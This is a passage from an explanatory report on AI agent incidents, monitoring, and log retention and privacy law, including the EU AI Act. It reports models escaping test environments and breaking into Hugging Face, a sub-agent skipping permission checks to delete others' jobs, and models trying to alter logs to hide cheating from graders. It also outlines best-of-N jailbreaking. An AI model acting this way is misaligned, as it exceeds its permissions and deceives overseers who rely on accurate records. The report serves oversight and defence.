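OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the models often stated their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its search for this kind of behaviour, so new kinds of behaviour would be harder to catch. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff who knew about the message board two weeks before the break-in let the evaluation run.

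Several of OpenAI's changes therefore concern the response to alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if the monitors flag something serious and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. It is also writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised contact between agents, and who can decide to stop a run. Other changes cut off network access and add the same basic monitoring to all research environments.

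The investigation also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, in some cases by abusing compaction. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. That supports keeping the record where the agent can't write to it, though a successful attempt would also be the hardest to observe.

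OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. thezvi calls the events at OpenAI "total failures". The timeline fits thezvi's view better. The combination may have been rare, but it lasted two months and people repeatedly noticed parts of it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, and METR and the research organisation Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour for their own report.

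### Missing records, unread records and failed controls

| Incident | What exposed it | Records that existed | What investigators lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted jobs | The damage | The result of the deletion | The sub-agents' transcripts |
| Contractor traffic | Not reported | Transcripts | Classifier flags from the time |
| Unauthorised internet access | OpenAI's disclosure, then the preparation of files for METR | Transcripts with reasoning | A correct list of runs that had reached the internet |
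| Hugging Face | An alert about other activity, then a comparison of records with Hugging Face | Transcripts with reasoning, security alerts and files on the server | A separate login for each workload, and one team that knew about all the alerts |

Only the deleted jobs involved a permanent loss. With the contractors, the missing flags mattered less because investigators could read the conversations behind them. The other two cases were mainly failures to read or connect existing records, much like Anthropic's 2025 case of misrouted requests.

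Fuller logging wouldn't have prevented the first harmful act in any of the four cases. The sub-agent could delete other people's jobs because it had skipped the permission checks, and a log would have recorded the deletion without stopping it. Preventing the harm in the contractors' conversations would have required working classifiers. Anthropic believes its four break-ins wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, in tests that ran without the company's usual safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were less than 1% as likely to attack systems outside the task when they were given the instructions and harness from its commercial coding agent.

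Reading the records sooner could have prevented later harm. Anthropic's January break-in involved an older model than the other three, so it probably came first. All four followed from the same kind of mistake in one partner's evaluations. If someone had read the January transcript that month and had the partner's environments checked, the other three might not have happened. If OpenAI had acted on the June alert, it would have had two weeks to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

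Missing records are probably more common than these cases suggest. Anthropic learned about its unlogged sub-agents only because they broke something people were using, and an unlogged agent that caused no visible damage would not appear in any report. Companies also choose what to disclose, and Anthropic removed one incident from the public version of its August report. According to The Next Web, an instance of Claude that reviewed the draft considered that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an outline of it. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but published the report without the incident.

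Anthropic eventually plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development work and AI searching them for problems. thezvi thinks the company isn't close to this and that it wouldn't be enough. Such logging would have provided a transcript of the deleted jobs, and might have led to the discovery of the January break-in months earlier. It would have made less difference in June, when OpenAI staff had found the message board and judged that the evaluation could continue.

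## Privacy, retention and legal duties to keep logs

Anthropic could search for misuse and break-ins months afterwards because it had kept the transcripts. Keeping transcripts that long in an ordinary product would mean keeping customers' medical questions, passwords and letters to their lawyers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and sometimes lets people demand its deletion sooner. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months.

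### One name in eleven records

Suppose the user's message in the nine-call example had included a customer's name. Five calls would receive it: the router, the safety classifier, the main model's first call, the compaction and the title. In the set-up with four recording points, the main model's call and the compaction would each leave four records and the other three calls one each, so the name would be in 11 records. That doesn't count the answer, the compaction summary or anything kept by the company that wrote the title.

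If the customer asks for deletion, the company has to find the eight records on its own systems and ask the provider about the other three. Longer runs leave more copies to delete, because a name in the first message of a hundred-call task can appear in a hundred prompts. If each log stored each piece of text only once, there would be one copy to delete per log.

Logged copies also weaken access controls. If a prompt contains a password, anyone who can open the log can read it, including engineers who have no access to the system it unlocks. Law firms have a similar problem with privileged material (confidential communications between lawyers and clients), because showing it to outsiders can weaken its legal protection.

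### Why OpenTelemetry makes message text optional

OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and responses out of traces by default, citing storage costs, regulation, and the need for different access rules for user data and operational data. An engineer investigating slow responses needs timings from thousands of traces but has no reason to read anyone's messages. If the messages are stored in the same spans as the timings, the engineer can read them anyway.

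The default for capturing prompts and responses is now stricter than in an earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, which let tracing software capture them as long as developers could turn this off.

Developers who want to record the text of prompts and responses can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release. For products with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference to it on the span. The tracing software can pass each prompt and response to a hook that the developer writes, and the hook can redact the text before uploading it.

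Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, this hook should run whether or not sampling keeps the span. This can preserve the text of a harmful call when the sampler discards the trace, but it also means that users' text needs its own deletion date. The conventions don't yet define a common format for the reference to the stored text, so a monitor that covers several products may have to handle several formats.

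### What each safeguard removes from an investigation

| Safeguard | What the company still has | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| A small record of every call, without text | Times, models, token counts and parent links | What the model read and wrote |
| Text in separate storage | Everything, as long as both stores last | The text, if it expires first or the reference breaks |
| Redaction | The text with personal details masked | Names, addresses and whether two of them matched |
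| Encryption with logged access | Everything, for people who can use the key | Time, or all the text if the key holder refuses access |
| Short retention | Everything until the deadline | Everything after it |

Redaction can hide the mistake an investigator is looking for. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an invoice to one address and the agent sends it to another. If the log replaces both addresses with "[EMAIL]", the instruction and the action appear to match. Giving each address its own code, such as "email-7" and "email-9", shows that they differ without revealing either one.

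An ordinary hash is a poor choice for these codes because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. A modern computer can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in minutes. A hash that depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the company stores the key separately from the log.

Software can automate the redaction, but it makes mistakes. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that masks personal data and can run on a company's own machines. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, it detects eight categories of data, including names, addresses and passwords, but works less well in languages other than English. It also doesn't guarantee anonymisation that meets legal standards.

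devtake's *OpenAI Privacy Filter* quotes a warning from OpenAI that errors are more likely in short text. The filter might therefore mask a name in a long conversation but leave it in the chat's title. Repeated copies add to the risk. If a filter caught 98% of names and its errors were independent, it would miss at least one of the 11 copies 20% of the time (1 − 0.98¹¹).

Encryption with logged access removes the least information from the logs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes such controls for conversations the company keeps for safety monitoring. Staff can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one, for example after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These controls work well for investigating one known incident. Searching for similar cases is harder, because someone has to authorise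 a program to decrypt and read many other people's conversations.

Short retention does the most damage when people discover an incident late. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in about seven months later, so even a six-month limit would have deleted the transcript. Logs of test runs usually contain far less customer data than logs from a public product, so a company can reasonably keep them longer.

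### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the AI provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts or responses after processing them. The contract doesn't stop the customer from keeping its own log, which may be the only one left after an incident.

Promises of zero data retention have exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic keeps files that customers upload through its Files API until they delete them, and it may cache some data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for output in a fixed structure.

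Under zero retention, the provider deletes text that the customer may have no way to record. In the nine-call example, only the provider had a record of the safety classifier's call. If the provider deletes that record's text, nobody can later check why the classifier approved the request.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The change affected businesses with zero-retention agreements, because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans.

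Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). The attack is obvious when the 300 near-copies are viewed together, even though any one of them might look like an odd but harmless question.

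This example supports keeping some logs, but not necessarily for 30 days, because an attacker can send 300 prompts in an hour. Espionage and extortion campaigns, which Anthropic also mentions, are better reasons for a long window. Stolen keys are a still more convincing reason, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that same customer, and that it caught several of them only by examining many requests together.

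In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules.

Many customers accepted the security argument for the rule, but it still caused them problems. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, regulated companies often have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They wanted their own trained staff to review any flagged conversation. Letting another company store their data would also have required them to notify their own customers and change contracts.

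On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an alternative to its data retention requirement, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default, including for the new Fable 5.2. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change, which the article describes as backing away from the requirement.

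The rule can also mean that Anthropic keeps only part of the record of a single request. Anthropic applies retention by workspace, which is a part of a customer's account with its own settings. Other workspaces can keep zero retention if they use only older models. In the nine-call example, the sub-agent has its own key. If that key belongs to a zero-retention workspace, Anthropic would keep the main model's calls for 30 days but none of the sub-agent's, even though the sub-agent may have restarted the server.

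### Letting the customer hold the evidence

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. The customer stores prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for misuse and for agents that exceed their users' intentions. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates.

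OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. The customer can hold the data itself or let OpenAI store it encrypted with keys that only the customer has. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, which matters if the customer is the one misusing the model.

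Neither system detects patterns without stored data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system must retain something to detect behaviour over time. Gogia considers OpenAI's design workable but hard for customers to verify, and says it isn't a forensic record. Gogia also thinks zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer.

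This is a reasonable compromise for a bank with a large security team. A small company may store the text and never look at it, or delete it too early to explain an alert. Attacks on several customers are harder still to investigate. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. With customer-held storage, each company would have only part of the evidence, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether its systems can connect data that different customers hold. A rolling window would also miss an attacker who waits longer than the window between requests.

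### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. These duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it professionally. A company that builds a hiring tool on Claude is normally the provider of that tool, while Anthropic only supplies the model.

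| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically | The lifetime of the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that it controls | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs that it controls | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

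Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a system be able to record logs throughout its life, but it does not require anyone to keep every log for that long. The six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, requires something different. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

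A hiring company can't rely on a model provider's 30-day retention to meet the six-month minimum. A zero-retention contract doesn't remove the duty to keep logs, because the company still controls the logs from its own application. When a hosted search runs entirely on the model provider's servers, the company may control only a record of the request and the response.

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logging rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Most systems on the market before those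 dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

### Which of the nine calls count as events

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't define "event" or mention model calls. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, covers events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and letting deployers monitor its operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

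The Act has more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, presents a similar list as the minimum for all high-risk systems, which is more than the Act requires.

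To test Article 12 on the nine calls, suppose the assistant's servers control a city's water supply and the assistant counts as a safety component. That would make it high-risk under Annex III. A reading based on the three purposes might give these results:

| Call | Would Article 12 cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Router | Probably | A weaker model could explain a bad diagnosis |
| 2. Safety classifier | Yes | It decides whether a dangerous request goes ahead |
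| 3. Main model | Yes | It writes the sub-agent's task and could leave out the user's restriction |
| 4. Page summary | Probably | The diagnosis may depend on it |
| 5 and 6. Sub-agent | Yes | It can restart a server |
| 7. Compaction | Yes | It can lose the instruction not to restart anything |
| 8. Main model | Yes | It tells the operator what caused the fault |
| 9. Title | Probably not | It normally affects nothing except a label |

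On this reading, the log must include eight of the nine calls. A company could instead argue that each completed request is one event, and record only the user's message, the answers and any action taken. Its log would contain the same two model calls as the chat log. No court has had to choose between these readings, since the duty doesn't apply yet.

The broader reading fits the purposes better, because without a record of the compaction, a reviewer can't identify the risk it created. Even under that reading, the company doesn't necessarily have to keep all eight calls in full. The Act doesn't specify whether the record of an event must include its text, how records should link to one another, or what to do when only the model provider controls a safety classifier's log.

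A company could keep the small records for six months or more and delete most of the text sooner. That would limit the personal data in the log, but a record showing only that a compaction took place may not be enough to identify a risk. It would be safer to keep six months of full text for compactions, task descriptions and calls that led to lasting actions. Keeping a small record of the title call would also avoid an argument about whether it counts.

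*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions can't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. For example, a log might show that an operator approved a restart but not whether the operator had seen a warning about the water supply. This is a good argument for recording what the product displayed, but it is less certain that Article 12 requires it, because the Article specifies so little.

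### Standards and US rules

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on a European version. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the EU postponed the high-risk duties to make sure the necessary standards and support measures were in place.

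A company designing its logs now therefore has to make its own choices and may have to change them later. Giving each call a stable identifier and storing the text separately should be useful whatever the final standard requires.

The United States appears to have no general federal duty to log AI systems comparable to Article 12 of the EU AI Act. Some sectors have their own logging rules, such as the requirement that health-care organisations record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Courts can also order a company to keep records for a lawsuit. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted.

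The closest guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. SP 800-53 calls for organisations to decide which events to log and, for each one, to record what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. An optional control limits the personal data in those records. NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general, so a company that follows it still has to decide whether compacting a conversation or generating a chat title counts as an event.
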